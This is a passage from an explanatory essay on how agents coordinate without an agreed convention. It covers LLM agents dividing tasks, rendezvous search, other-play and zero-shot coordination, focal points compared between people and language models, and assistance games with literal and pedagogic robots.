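| Predict the partner, then respond | 72.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 | 71.1 |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.6 |

The agents need both the prompt and distinct labels to coordinate well. When Yuan and colleagues kept the Theory of Scene prompt but described both agents identically, success with light balls and no randomness fell to 0.7%. Calling the agents A0 and A1 raised it to 92.7%, and calling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%.

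Both agents receive the same prompt, which contains the rules for dividing the work. Yuan and colleagues say the agents derive this division from the scene, which is partly true, since the agents must recognise which rule fits which ball. But the arrangement is closer to a locker-room agreement than to two strangers working things out. The agreement is very general, because the same text also did well in a cooking game and in a game about sharing a common resource.

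They also conclude that randomness can't replace a distinction between the agents. When the agents had identical descriptions, the highest randomness setting raised success with light balls to only 11.3%. This seems to result from how the model samples rather than from a limit of randomness itself. Two agents that picked uniformly among the remaining light balls would clear the table within ten steps about 98% of the time, because they could collide six times and still finish. A language model's choices are probably far from uniform, since it strongly prefers some balls to others. Uniform choice would work very badly for heavy balls, though, so the agents would still have to know when to randomise and when to take the first ball on the list.

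### Can models find the rule themselves?

In *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025), language models had to invent a way to stop making identical choices. Each agent sits on a ring with an odd number of places and chooses one of two colours, trying to differ from both neighbours. On such a ring at least one pair of neighbours must clash, so the aim is to have only one clash. If all the agents start with the same colour and all switch to avoid a clash, they clash again, and this can continue forever.

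The agents saw the recent history and could write themselves notes. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 100 means the fewest possible clashes throughout. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 57 to 73 over 15 steps, depending on the size of the ring, while the small model GPT-4.1 Nano scored below 5. In their notes, the o3 agents developed rules such as waiting a turn before switching. A simple program that updated its colour with probability 0.3 scored higher than o3, at 75 to 83, though o3 was better at keeping a good arrangement once it had reached one.

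In a few extra trials with three agents, the newer GPT-5.1 proposed that the agent with the smallest ID number should switch while the others stayed. The prompt included the IDs but no instruction to use them this way. So a capable model can sometimes turn a bare label into a rule, though Qwen3.5-35B did not do this with "Leader" when its thinking mode was off. Parsaee and colleagues also gave o3's finished notes to the smaller o3-mini, which had always failed on the three-place ring. With the notes, o3-mini succeeded in two trials out of three, so it could follow a rule it hadn't found itself.

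### Meeting on a line

Agents who want to meet can also benefit from taking different roles. In rendezvous search, two people try to find each other as soon as possible. Suppose Ana and Ben are 200 metres apart on a long foggy beach. They know the distance, but neither knows which way the other is, and they have no shared sense of left and right. Each can walk at most 100 metres a minute.

If they agreed on roles beforehand, Ben could stand still while Ana searched. She would walk 200 metres one way and, if she didn't find him, 400 metres back the other way, reaching him after 2 or 6 minutes, or 4 on average. They do better if Ben moves as well. While Ana follows the same path, he walks 100 metres in the direction he happens to face, returns, walks 200 metres in that direction and returns again. Depending on which side of Ana he starts and which way he faces, they meet after 1, 2, 4 or 6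 minutes, all equally likely, for an average of 3.25. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2026) report in *Faster Symmetric Rendezvous on Four or More Locations* that this average is optimal.

Without roles, both must follow the same plan and rely on private coin flips to behave differently. Nobody knows the best plan, but its average time lies between 4.152 and 4.2574 minutes. These are still the best bounds given in *Oblivious Self-Distance Symmetric Rendezvous on the Integer Line* (Georgiou, Gravel and colleagues, 2026). Ana and Ben therefore take between 28% and 31% longer without roles. Georgiou and colleagues show that if they also remembered only their distance from where they started, and moved in 100-metre steps, the best average would be about 6.47 minutes.

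The difference is larger when there are many separate places to look. With $n$ rooms and one move per minute, one person can wait while the other tours the rooms in random order, which takes $(n-1)/2$ minutes on average. No plan has a shorter average time, according to *On the effect of symmetry requirement for rendezvous on the complete graph* (2020). When $n$ is large, the best known plan without roles takes about $0.83n$ minutes on average, and Cembrano and colleagues cite a proof that no plan without roles can average less than about $0.64n$. With a hundred rooms, the averages are roughly 50 minutes with roles and 83 without.

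### People, assistants and copies

Ana and her assistant are never in the position of Angluin's identical agents, because each knows which of them is the person. They still need a rule for dividing the work, as the Leader and Follower did. If they have eight hotels to phone, "Ana takes the top half" is enough. The assistant can also wait to see which hotel Ana calls, then call a different one.

Even without a rule, two agents that think differently collide less. Yuan and colleagues paired an agent that only reasoned about the scene with one that predicted its partner. The pair completed 97.3% of the light-ball episodes, far more than either kind managed with a copy of itself. But differences also make it harder for agents to meet. When two agents of the simpler kind saw the list of balls in opposite orders, their success rose from 40.7% to 94.7% with light balls and fell from 96.7% to zero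 with heavy ones. All these agents were programs, so the numbers may not carry over to a person and an assistant, but the direction of the effects probably does, since the two rarely see a problem the same way.

When several copies work for one person, whoever starts them can number them and tell them how to divide the work by number. Boldi and colleagues concede that handing out identifiers is simple in practice, but add that identifiers can get lost or corrupted. Coordination is harder when Ana's copy and Ben's copy compete for the last table in a restaurant, because nobody started them together. They would need a rule built into the assistant, such as comparing random draws. Using assistants from different companies may not avoid the problem, since Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that even distinct language models produce strikingly similar outputs.

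Large groups sometimes can't share equally even if they want to. In the resource game that Yuan and colleagues used, a pool of 100 units doubles after each harvest, up to its capacity, so the group can safely take 50 units a round. With 100 agents, each one's fair share is half a unit, but the game allows only whole units, so half the agents must take one unit and the rest nothing. Numbering the agents gives them different roles, and the round number is a signal they all see, so they can take turns. Even-numbered agents can harvest in even rounds and odd-numbered agents in odd rounds.

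## What it costs to lack an agreed convention

The value of an agreement is the best payoff that two agents can expect with it, minus the best they can expect without it:

$$W = J^* - J_0.$$

As before, $J^*$ is the value of the best joint policy. $J_0$ is the value when both agents can reason as well as they like, and each may assume that the other reasons the same way, but they have had no chance to agree on which of several equally good plans to follow.

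In the suitcase version of Ana's problem, agreeing to always use North gives an average payoff of 1.5. Without an agreement, Ana can't predict where the assistant will buy, so she should go to the station that suits her. They then match half the time and get 2 when they do, which averages 1, so the agreement is worth 0.5. A baseline of both choosing at random, which averages 0.75, would overstate the agreement's value, because Ana can do better than that without one.

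### Levers, cats and dogs

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine two strangers who each pull one of ten levers. They get 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the levers all look alike, the strangers can only pick at random, and they match one time in ten. Agreeing on a lever beforehand would raise their expected score by 0.9 points, from 0.1 to 1.

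Now suppose that one of the ten levers pays only 0.9. Picking at random among the other nine gives $1/9 \approx 0.11$, but both strangers can identify the odd lever, and if both pull it they get 0.9. Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If each pulls the odd lever with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, they expect

$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9},$$

which is largest at $q = 1$. An agreement is now worth only 0.1. Making one lever slightly worse has made the strangers nine times better off, because it gave them a lever they could tell apart from the rest. With $m$ identical levers that pay 1 and a distinct one that pays $c$, an agreement is worth $1 - \max(c, 1/m)$.

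The strangers in the lever game have no agreed lever to choose. Two people can also lack an agreed code for signals, as in Cat and Dog, a game from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, tries to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points, or she can remove the wall for a 5-point deduction. She can also end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5.

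| How Alice and Bob play | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both use the same light code | 10 |
| They use opposite codes | −10 |
| Each picks one of the two codes at random | 0 on average |
| Alice removes the wall | 5 |
| Alice ends the game | 1 |

They need to agree on a single bit, which of the two codes to use, and agreeing is worth $10 - 5 = 5$ every time they play. Without that agreement, signalling beats removing the wall only if their codes match more than three times in four. A coin toss that both can see doesn't supply this bit, and neither does Ana's time stamp.

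Learning agents run into the same problem. In self-play, an agent trains with the partner it will be tested with, while cross-play tests it with a partner trained separately. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents on Cat and Dog by self-play. All ten pairs learned a code, but in cross-play about half the combinations scored 10 and half scored −10. A second method trained agents to respond to a partner who acts at random. Playing on with a random Bob earns about 0.17 on average, so Alice's best response was to end the game for 1. When the researchers added further levels of reasoning about the partner, these agents also settled on arbitrary codes.

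Agents trained by the paper's own method, off-belief learning, removed the wall and earned 5 with every partner. They interpret their partner's past moves as if those moves had been random, so they learn only the facts a move directly reveals, but they expect sensible play from then on.

### Other-play and the label-free problem

Other-play, the method in Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper, reaches the same answer through the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of the states, observations and actions that leaves all the probabilities and payoffs unchanged. Swapping two of the nine good levers is a symmetry, but swapping a good lever with the 0.9 lever is not. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, other-play looks for the joint policy that maximises

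$$J_{\text{OP}}(\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\gamma_1, \phi(\gamma_2))\big],$$

with $\phi$ drawn uniformly. During training, each agent sees the game through its own random relabelling, so it can't count on its partner to know which lever is "lever 3".

"Always pull lever 3" scores 1/9 by this measure, and "always pull the odd lever" scores 0.9. In Cat and Dog, swapping the two animals turns one light code into the other, so each code scores 0, while removing the wall still scores 5. In Ana's problem, swapping both the stations and the two suitcase cases turns "always North" into "always South". Her best rule is again to go where it suits her, which scores 1. In all three games, the highest other-play score equals $J_0$.

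Hu and colleagues trained agents on the lever game 30 times with self-play and 30 times with other-play. The self-play agents scored 1 with their training partners but failed with strangers, while the other-play agents scored 0.9 with both. Hu and colleagues also argued that if all designers use other-play, none of them can do better by switching to another method.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a gap in that argument. (Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner with no joint practice beforehand.) The argument assumes that only one joint policy has the highest other-play score. To examine the assumption, they defined a label-free coordination game, which is played by the designers of the agents:

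1. Each designer receives a copy of the same team problem, with the states, actions, observations and agents randomly relabelled.
2. Each runs a learning algorithm on that copy, which produces a complete joint policy.
3. Each policy is translated back into the original labels, and each designer keeps only one agent's part of it.
4. These parts play together, and all the designers receive the resulting payoff.

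The label-free coordination problem is to find the one algorithm that would be best to recommend to all the designers.

The counterexample is a lever game with two levers and two rounds. A match scores 1 and a mismatch scores −1, and after the first round each player sees what the other did. In the first round they can only choose at random, so their expected score is 0. If they mismatch, they have to choose at random again. If they match, they can match again for certain by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either rule gives an expected total of 0.5 when both players follow it, and other-play ranks the two equally. If one player repeats and the other switches, they mismatch in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and the expected total is −0.5. When independent training runs learn the two rules equally often, the average total across pairings is 0. Knowing which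 rule the other player had learned would raise that average by half a point, so players trained with other-play still need one more bit of agreement. If they fully agreed on which lever to pull, they would score 2.

Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule that ranks the policies with the highest other-play score, and prove the result is optimal for the label-free problem. In their implementation, every designer uses a neural network with the same random starting weights. After the program strips out the labels, the network assigns a number to each possible course of play, and each designer picks the policy with the highest average number. In two test games, agents chosen this way came close to the best possible score when paired with strangers.

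They nevertheless consider this solution unsatisfactory, because agreeing on a network's random weights is the kind of arbitrary agreement that the problem was meant to rule out. A bias towards simple rules, which would favour repeating over switching, seems more legitimate because designers might share it without discussion. But in another of their games, every policy that other-play recommends has one particular player switch after a mismatch, and there is no natural way to decide which player that should be. They would prefer both players to choose at random in that game, even though this scores lower. They propose that designers should be allowed to share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds, and they admit that the boundary is vague. The value of a convention therefore depends on how much we assume the parties already share.

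### Language models that call an arbitrary code natural

A language model reads a description of the game, so it might use the names of the levers and lights to coordinate. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this in nine small games. In one, two agents have to pass each other in a tunnel that is too narrow for both at one point. In another, a bridge collapses if both stay on it too long. The rest include Cat and Dog, ten-round versions of it, small card games that reward using a code, and games where both agents must choose the same lever or table cell. The prompts stated that the agents would be scored with independently developed partners.

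Some of the agents chose one move at a time. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice in Cat and Dog, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but it used "light on" for a cat to avoid paying for the wall. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code the natural one and guessed wrong. Gemini always used the same code, so it did well with a copy of itself and badly with others.

Three other models, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Each run involved only one animal, and the models may have paired it with the more noticeable signal. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, reliably removed the wall.

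When Hayler and colleagues told models in the prompt that their partner was a copy, coordination got worse, even though a copy should find the same code natural. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time. With the added information, it did so about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, and this fell to around 50%. Knowing that the partner is a copy helps only a model that settles on the same code every time, and most of these models didn't.

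Other agents wrote a program in advance that covered both roles, and these programs often relied on order. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so "on" meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so "off" meant cat. Alphabetical order can also depend on the language, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same short statement of principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It rules out any action that depends on a signalling code that an equivalent code could replace, or on roles that the players could swap. It doesn't mention cats, dogs or lights. The table shows the average scores in Cat and Dog for programs written by five models:

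| Who plays | No shared definition | With the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles from one program | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs from the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs from different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

The first and last rows are close to the theoretical values of 10 with a shared code, 0 with codes picked at random, and 5 for removing the wall. Agreeing on the general principle raised the score between different models by about 5 points, and agreeing on an actual code would have added roughly another 5.

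The definition was even more reliable for agents that chose one move at a time. Hayler and colleagues paired four models in all sixteen combinations, including each model with itself, for five games per pairing. The average score was 3.3 without the definition, and every game scored 5 with it. When the models were shown examples of good coordination in three other games, the average was 4.3, but some pairs still scored below zero.

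The same caution hurts in games that reward a convention. In one ten-round version of Cat and Dog, players can settle on a code in the early rounds and use it afterwards. Without the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, both took the safe option in every round and scored 50. On the bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each agent waited for the other to go first. Its average score still improved from about −150 to −16, since a stalled crossing loses far fewer points than a collapsed bridge.

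A language model also searched for a better definition. The one it found was about two thirds shorter and recommended actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It worked better than the hand-written definition for Grok 4.1 Fast when Grok chose one move at a time.

The names in the description sometimes helped. In one of the card games, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and can signal it with action A or C. Either of the two possible codes earns 10 if both players use it, and a safe action earns 8. Programs from different models nearly always matched A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.5. Other-play would have chosen the safe action, because it ignores names. The definition also discouraged the code, and the average fell to 7.1.

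A label can also favor a different option than the payoffs do. In a game where one lever paid 1.01 and a big red arrow pointed to another, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the one with the higher payoff.

### How far salience can stand in for agreement

When A goes with 1 and C with 2, the players are relying on a focal point, an option that stands out. Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his best-known question, two people have to meet in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. Most of the people he asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100.

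Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden studied such questions in the laboratory in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). They compared people who simply gave an answer with people who were trying to match a partner. The second group matched much more often. With Nicholas Bardsley, they later tested two explanations in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010). According to cognitive hierarchy theory, people guess what their partner would pick if the partner didn't think much, and then choose that. According to the theory of team reasoning, they ask which way of choosing would work best if both followed it, which could lead both to an odd option that neither would have picked alone.

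About 50 people in Amsterdam and 50 in Nottingham answered 14 questions each, under three instructions: pick an option, guess what a partner picked, or coordinate with a partner. Researchers score such answers with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen people gave the same answer. If $n_j$ of $n$ people choose option $j$, and there are $k$ options, the index is

$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{n_j(n_j - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

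Multiplying $C$ by the number of options, $k$, gives the normalised index, which is about 1 if people choose at random and $k$ if they all agree. If 50 people split 30, 10, 5, 3 and 2 across five options, then $C = 988/2450 \approx 0.40$ and the normalised index is about 2.

In Amsterdam, people scored 1.27 when guessing and 1.85 when coordinating, so they must have done more than predict each other's picks. In Nottingham, the scores were 1.98 and 2.18, so guessing alone explains most of the success. Bardsley and colleagues found support for team reasoning in the Amsterdam experiment and for cognitive hierarchy in the Nottingham one.

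With five options, a score of 2.18 means two people match about 44% of the time, compared with 20% by chance and 100% with an agreement. Salience therefore provided about three tenths of the improvement over chance that an agreement would provide.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, put the same questions to more than 20 models, asking each question 90 times with the options in different orders. The table gives average normalised scores for people and for two families of large models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen:

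| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Models from one family did about as well as people or better. Their lead was largest under "pick", when nobody was trying to match anyone. Much of that lead probably comes from how little a model's answers vary, since a program that always gave the same answer would get the top score without taking a partner into account. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

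Models also did well with people when position on a board provided the cue. In the Bargaining Table game, two players separately assign each disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Two students together earned about 51 over a series of boards. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B replaced one of them and played against recorded student choices, the total was about 61. A simple program that assigned every disc to the nearer player did even better, with about 66.

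### Where culture defeats the models

The Nottingham questions on which the models did worst depended on what people there would think of first. When people tried to match each other's choice from five times of the week, they chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Aharon and colleagues then told the models that they were from Nottingham and had a human partner from there. The models chose Saturday night almost every time, and their score rose to 4.74 out of 5.

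Asking models for the option most different from the others didn't help them match people when the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida. Models tended to choose the first option listed, but with this prompt they almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. Their score under "coordinate" was then 2.86, close to the human score of 2.88, but a model that chooses Ontario doesn't match a person who chooses Florida. Similarly, when the options were things to win, people chose money, while models given the same prompt favoured "win nothing".

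For Ana and her assistant, agreement between a person and a model matters more than agreement within either group. Aharon and colleagues mixed human answers with answers from gpt-oss-120B. In the "coordinate" condition, the normalised index for the mixed answers was lower than for people alone, by 0.54 on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 on the Nottingham ones.

These figures understate the problem, because the mixture still includes pairs of people and pairs of model answers. In an even mixture, a quarter of the pairs are two people, a quarter are two model answers, and half are one of each. A fall of 0.87 from 2.18 leaves 1.31. The model's index with itself can hardly be below 1, so if $X$ is the index for a person paired with the model,

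$$1.31 \ge \tfrac14 \cdot 2.18 + \tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 X,$$

which makes $X$ at most about 1.03. On the Nottingham questions, a person and the model apparently matched no more often than if they had chosen at random. In fairness to the model, its instructions said that its partner was another language model. With the prompt about a human partner from the same city, the losses shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

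### Why more reasoning did not help

Aharon and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve its results and sometimes made them worse. Its longer reasoning traces often ended in an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in a list the researchers had shuffled.

In Cat and Dog, the effect of reasoning depended on the model. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because it more often assumed a shared code that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose only from 6% to 11%.

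The two kinds of task may explain part of the difference. In Cat and Dog, a model that thinks for long enough can work out that there is no reason to prefer one code over the other, and that removing the wall is safe. When the options are 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, a model can't work out which to choose from the payoffs, and thinking longer turns up more reasons to choose differently. People in Nottingham mostly chose 2000 when guessing what a partner would pick. Many models chose 1979, the only prime number, and gpt-oss-120B, when prompted to think like a local and reason at length, often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the league that year.

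## Inferring intent from behaviour

An assistant that sees what Ana does before it has to act can go by her behaviour, and then it doesn't need to guess which option she would find obvious. In the suitcase problem, suppose the assistant can tell whether her travel card has registered at a tram stop on the way to South. She taps her card there on nine in ten of her trips to South, and also on two in ten of her trips to North, when she has an errand nearby. If the assistant considers the two stations equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

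$$P(\text{South} \mid \text{tap}) = \frac{0.5 \cdot 0.9}{0.5 \cdot 0.9 + 0.5 \cdot 0.2} \approx 0.82,$$

so after a tap it buys from South. Without a tap, it buys from North. If Ana goes wherever suits her, the assistant picks the same station 85% of the time, and the expected payoff is 2 · 0.85 = 1.7.

Agreeing to always use North gave only 1.5, so inference beats the convention here. Inference requires no preparation except that the assistant know Ana's habits, because going where it suits her was already her best choice when the two had no agreement. But if the assistant read her movements correctly less than 75% of the time, the pair would do better to agree on a station and ignore the tram stop.

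### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this kind of problem a general form. It started from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what someone wants by assuming that she pursues it efficiently. Using these methods to build a helpful robot raises two problems. The first is that a robot that learns that a person wants coffee might start trying to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of serving the person's objective, whatever it turns out to be. The second problem, which is harder, is that someone who makes her coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher, because she doesn't stop to show it where she keeps the spare supplies.

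Their model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, is a team problem with two players, a person $H$ and a robot $R$:

1. Nature draws a starting state $s_0$ and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. Both players know the probabilities.
2. The person observes $\theta$ and the robot doesn't.
3. At each step, both see the current state, choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$ at the same time, and then see what the other did.
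4. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, and the state changes.

The players want the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The robot learns about $\theta$ from the person's actions. If $b(\theta)$ is its current belief and $\pi^H(a \mid s, \theta)$ is the probability that a person who wants $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, then after seeing $a^H$ its belief becomes

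$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta).$$

Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither goal is written into the game. But the robot can apply the formula only if it has some idea of $\pi^H$, the rule the person follows. In the tram stop example, the probabilities of nine in ten and two in ten described that rule.

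### One planner for two agents

Finding the best joint policy for a team that acts over several steps is usually very hard, because each agent's best rule depends on the others' rules. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, simplify the search by imagining a coordinator who sees exactly what all the agents know in common. Unlike Meshram's coordinator, which handed out random signals, this one gives each agent a "prescription", a rule for what to do given each possible private observation. Each agent then looks up its own observation in its prescription.

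Suppose two agents share one binary observation, and each also has a private binary observation and two possible actions. An agent's complete rule covers four combinations of observations, so each agent has $2^4 = 16$ possible rules, and the pair has 256. The coordinator knows the common observation, so for each of its two values, an agent needs a prescription for only two cases. That gives each agent $2^2 = 4$ possible prescriptions and the pair $4 \cdot 4 = 16$, so there are 32 pairs to check across both values. The reduction grows quickly with the number of steps. In a two-step example from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2014), *The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control*, the search shrinks from $2^{40}$ possibilities, about a trillion, to $2^{14}$, about sixteen thousand.

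An assistance game suits this method particularly well, because both players see everything except $\theta$. The coordinator therefore knows exactly what the robot knows. At each step it gives the person a prescription such as "South if you have the suitcase, North if you don't", and gives the robot an action. When the person acts, the coordinator can update its belief about $\theta$ exactly, because it wrote the rule she is following. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a decision problem for a single planner, whose hidden states are pairs of a world state and a value of $\theta$. There is therefore a best joint policy that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at that belief.

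No such coordinator exists in practice, so both players have to work out the same plan beforehand and follow it, like the soccer team with its locker-room agreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the optimum is the best the pair can do if they coordinate perfectly before the person learns $\theta$, and that programming both a person and a robot to follow a set plan is "clearly infeasible in reality". They also leave aside how to choose among equally good plans. The best score in an assistance game may therefore include the value of a convention, so it can overstate what a robot would achieve by inference alone.

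### Four intents and two routes

A small example shows the difference between the two. Ana wants a seat on a train from either North or South station, in either the quiet coach or at a table. The four combinations are equally likely. She can reach either station by tram or bus, which are equally fast and cost the same. The assistant watches her set off and then buys one seat, which is worth 1 if it is exactly what she wanted and 0 otherwise.

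Without an agreement, she has no reason to prefer the tram or the bus. The assistant sees which station she is heading for, and this narrows her intent to two possibilities. Nothing she does helps it choose between them, so it is right half the time, however well it reasons.

Suppose Ana and the assistant have agreed that the tram means the quiet coach and the bus means a table. Ana gets to the station just as fast, and the assistant now always buys the right seat. The opposite code would work equally well, but both must use the same one. If Ana uses one code and the assistant reads the other, it still infers the right station but always buys the wrong seat.

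| What they share | Chance of the right seat |
|---|---|
| No code | ½ |
| The same code | 1 |
| Opposite codes | 0 |
| Codes that each picks at random | ½ on average |

Ana's intent is two bits. Her direction reveals one without a code, but her choice of vehicle can convey the other only under a code. If the assistant assumes the wrong code, it applies Bayes' rule correctly to a false $\pi^H$ and becomes certain of something untrue. If it instead assigns probability $p$ to Ana using the tram-for-quiet code, then after seeing her take the tram it should assign probability $p$ to the quiet coach, so at $p = \tfrac12$ it learns nothing from her choice of vehicle.

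The code would still be worthwhile if the bus were a little slower. Suppose the payoff drops by $c$ whenever Ana takes the bus. She takes it half the time, so the pair expects $1 - c/2$ instead of ½, which is an improvement for any $c$ below 1.

### Acting normally and acting to teach

People can also make their behaviour more informative without an agreed code. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Ana can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1 - \theta$, with every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she makes what she values most, she makes one of each only when $\theta$ is exactly ½. A robot that expects this will make 90 of whatever she made two of, or 50 of each if she made one of each.

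Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 to her, and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, they are worth 1, and the robot's output is worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own output and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is better whenever $92(1-\theta)$ and $92\theta$ are both below 51, that is, for $\theta$ between about 0.45 and 0.55. Over all values of $\theta$, the average total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because outside that range her ordinary behaviour already leads the robot to the right choice.

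In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared efficient demonstrations with demonstrations designed to teach, for 500 randomly drawn objectives. The efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there. In the paper's illustration, the teaching demonstrator visited both good areas. Robots that learned from the teaching demonstrations performed significantly better. They did best when they modelled the demonstrator as fairly but not perfectly efficient, because a perfectly efficient demonstrator would take the same path for many different objectives.

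In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examine whether a robot should assume that people are teaching it when they are. A literal person just pursues her objective, and a literal robot assumes that the person is literal. A pedagogic person chooses actions that inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

In their illustration, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. When grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass. To put numbers on this, suppose grass is allowed half the time. The robot gets 1 for a correct conclusion and 0 for a wrong one, or it can ask, which always gives it the right answer but reduces its reward to 0.8. After seeing someone on the pavement, a robot that assumes the person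 is literal thinks there is a one in three chance that grass is allowed, so it asks. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic is certain that grass is forbidden, so it doesn't ask.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal person** | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| **Pedagogic person** | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The pedagogic robot does best with the person it expects and worst with the other. Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds in every game with a common payoff. Let $L$ stand for literal and $P$ for pedagogic, and let $U_{PL}$ be the payoff for a pedagogic person with a literal robot, and so on, with the person always first. Then

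$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}.$$

The pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot does. A pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person does, by the definition of teaching. The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with her as the pedagogic robot does. Wrongly assuming that a person is literal is therefore a safer mistake than wrongly assuming that she is pedagogic.

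They then tested this on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 online workers moved through small grids with coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, which makes eight possible objectives, and a robot had to infer the right one from the moves. Half of the experiment rewarded people only for their own points. The other half also rewarded them for the points a learner would later score after watching them. In that half, people tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles.

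As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly, though not significantly, more accurate than the pedagogic robot. The pedagogic robot had done better with simulated teachers, who followed the pedagogic model exactly.

Real people seem to vary too much for the pedagogic robot. The literal model better described 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those who had a reason to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90%. People must also have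 departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

A more accurate model of people didn't solve the pedagogic robot's problem either. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict actions better and still be worse at recovering intents. In their example, one model makes the observed actions four times as likely as another does, but treats two intents as equally likely when it sees an ambiguous action. The other model favours the intent that was more often behind that action. They suggest putting the effort into robots that people find easy to teach.

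Interpreting a person's behaviour as teaching works like a convention, since it helps when both the person and the robot expect it and hurts when only the robot does. A robot that interprets behaviour literally needs less agreement with the person, and it still benefits if the person happens to teach.

### Signalling through actions that also count

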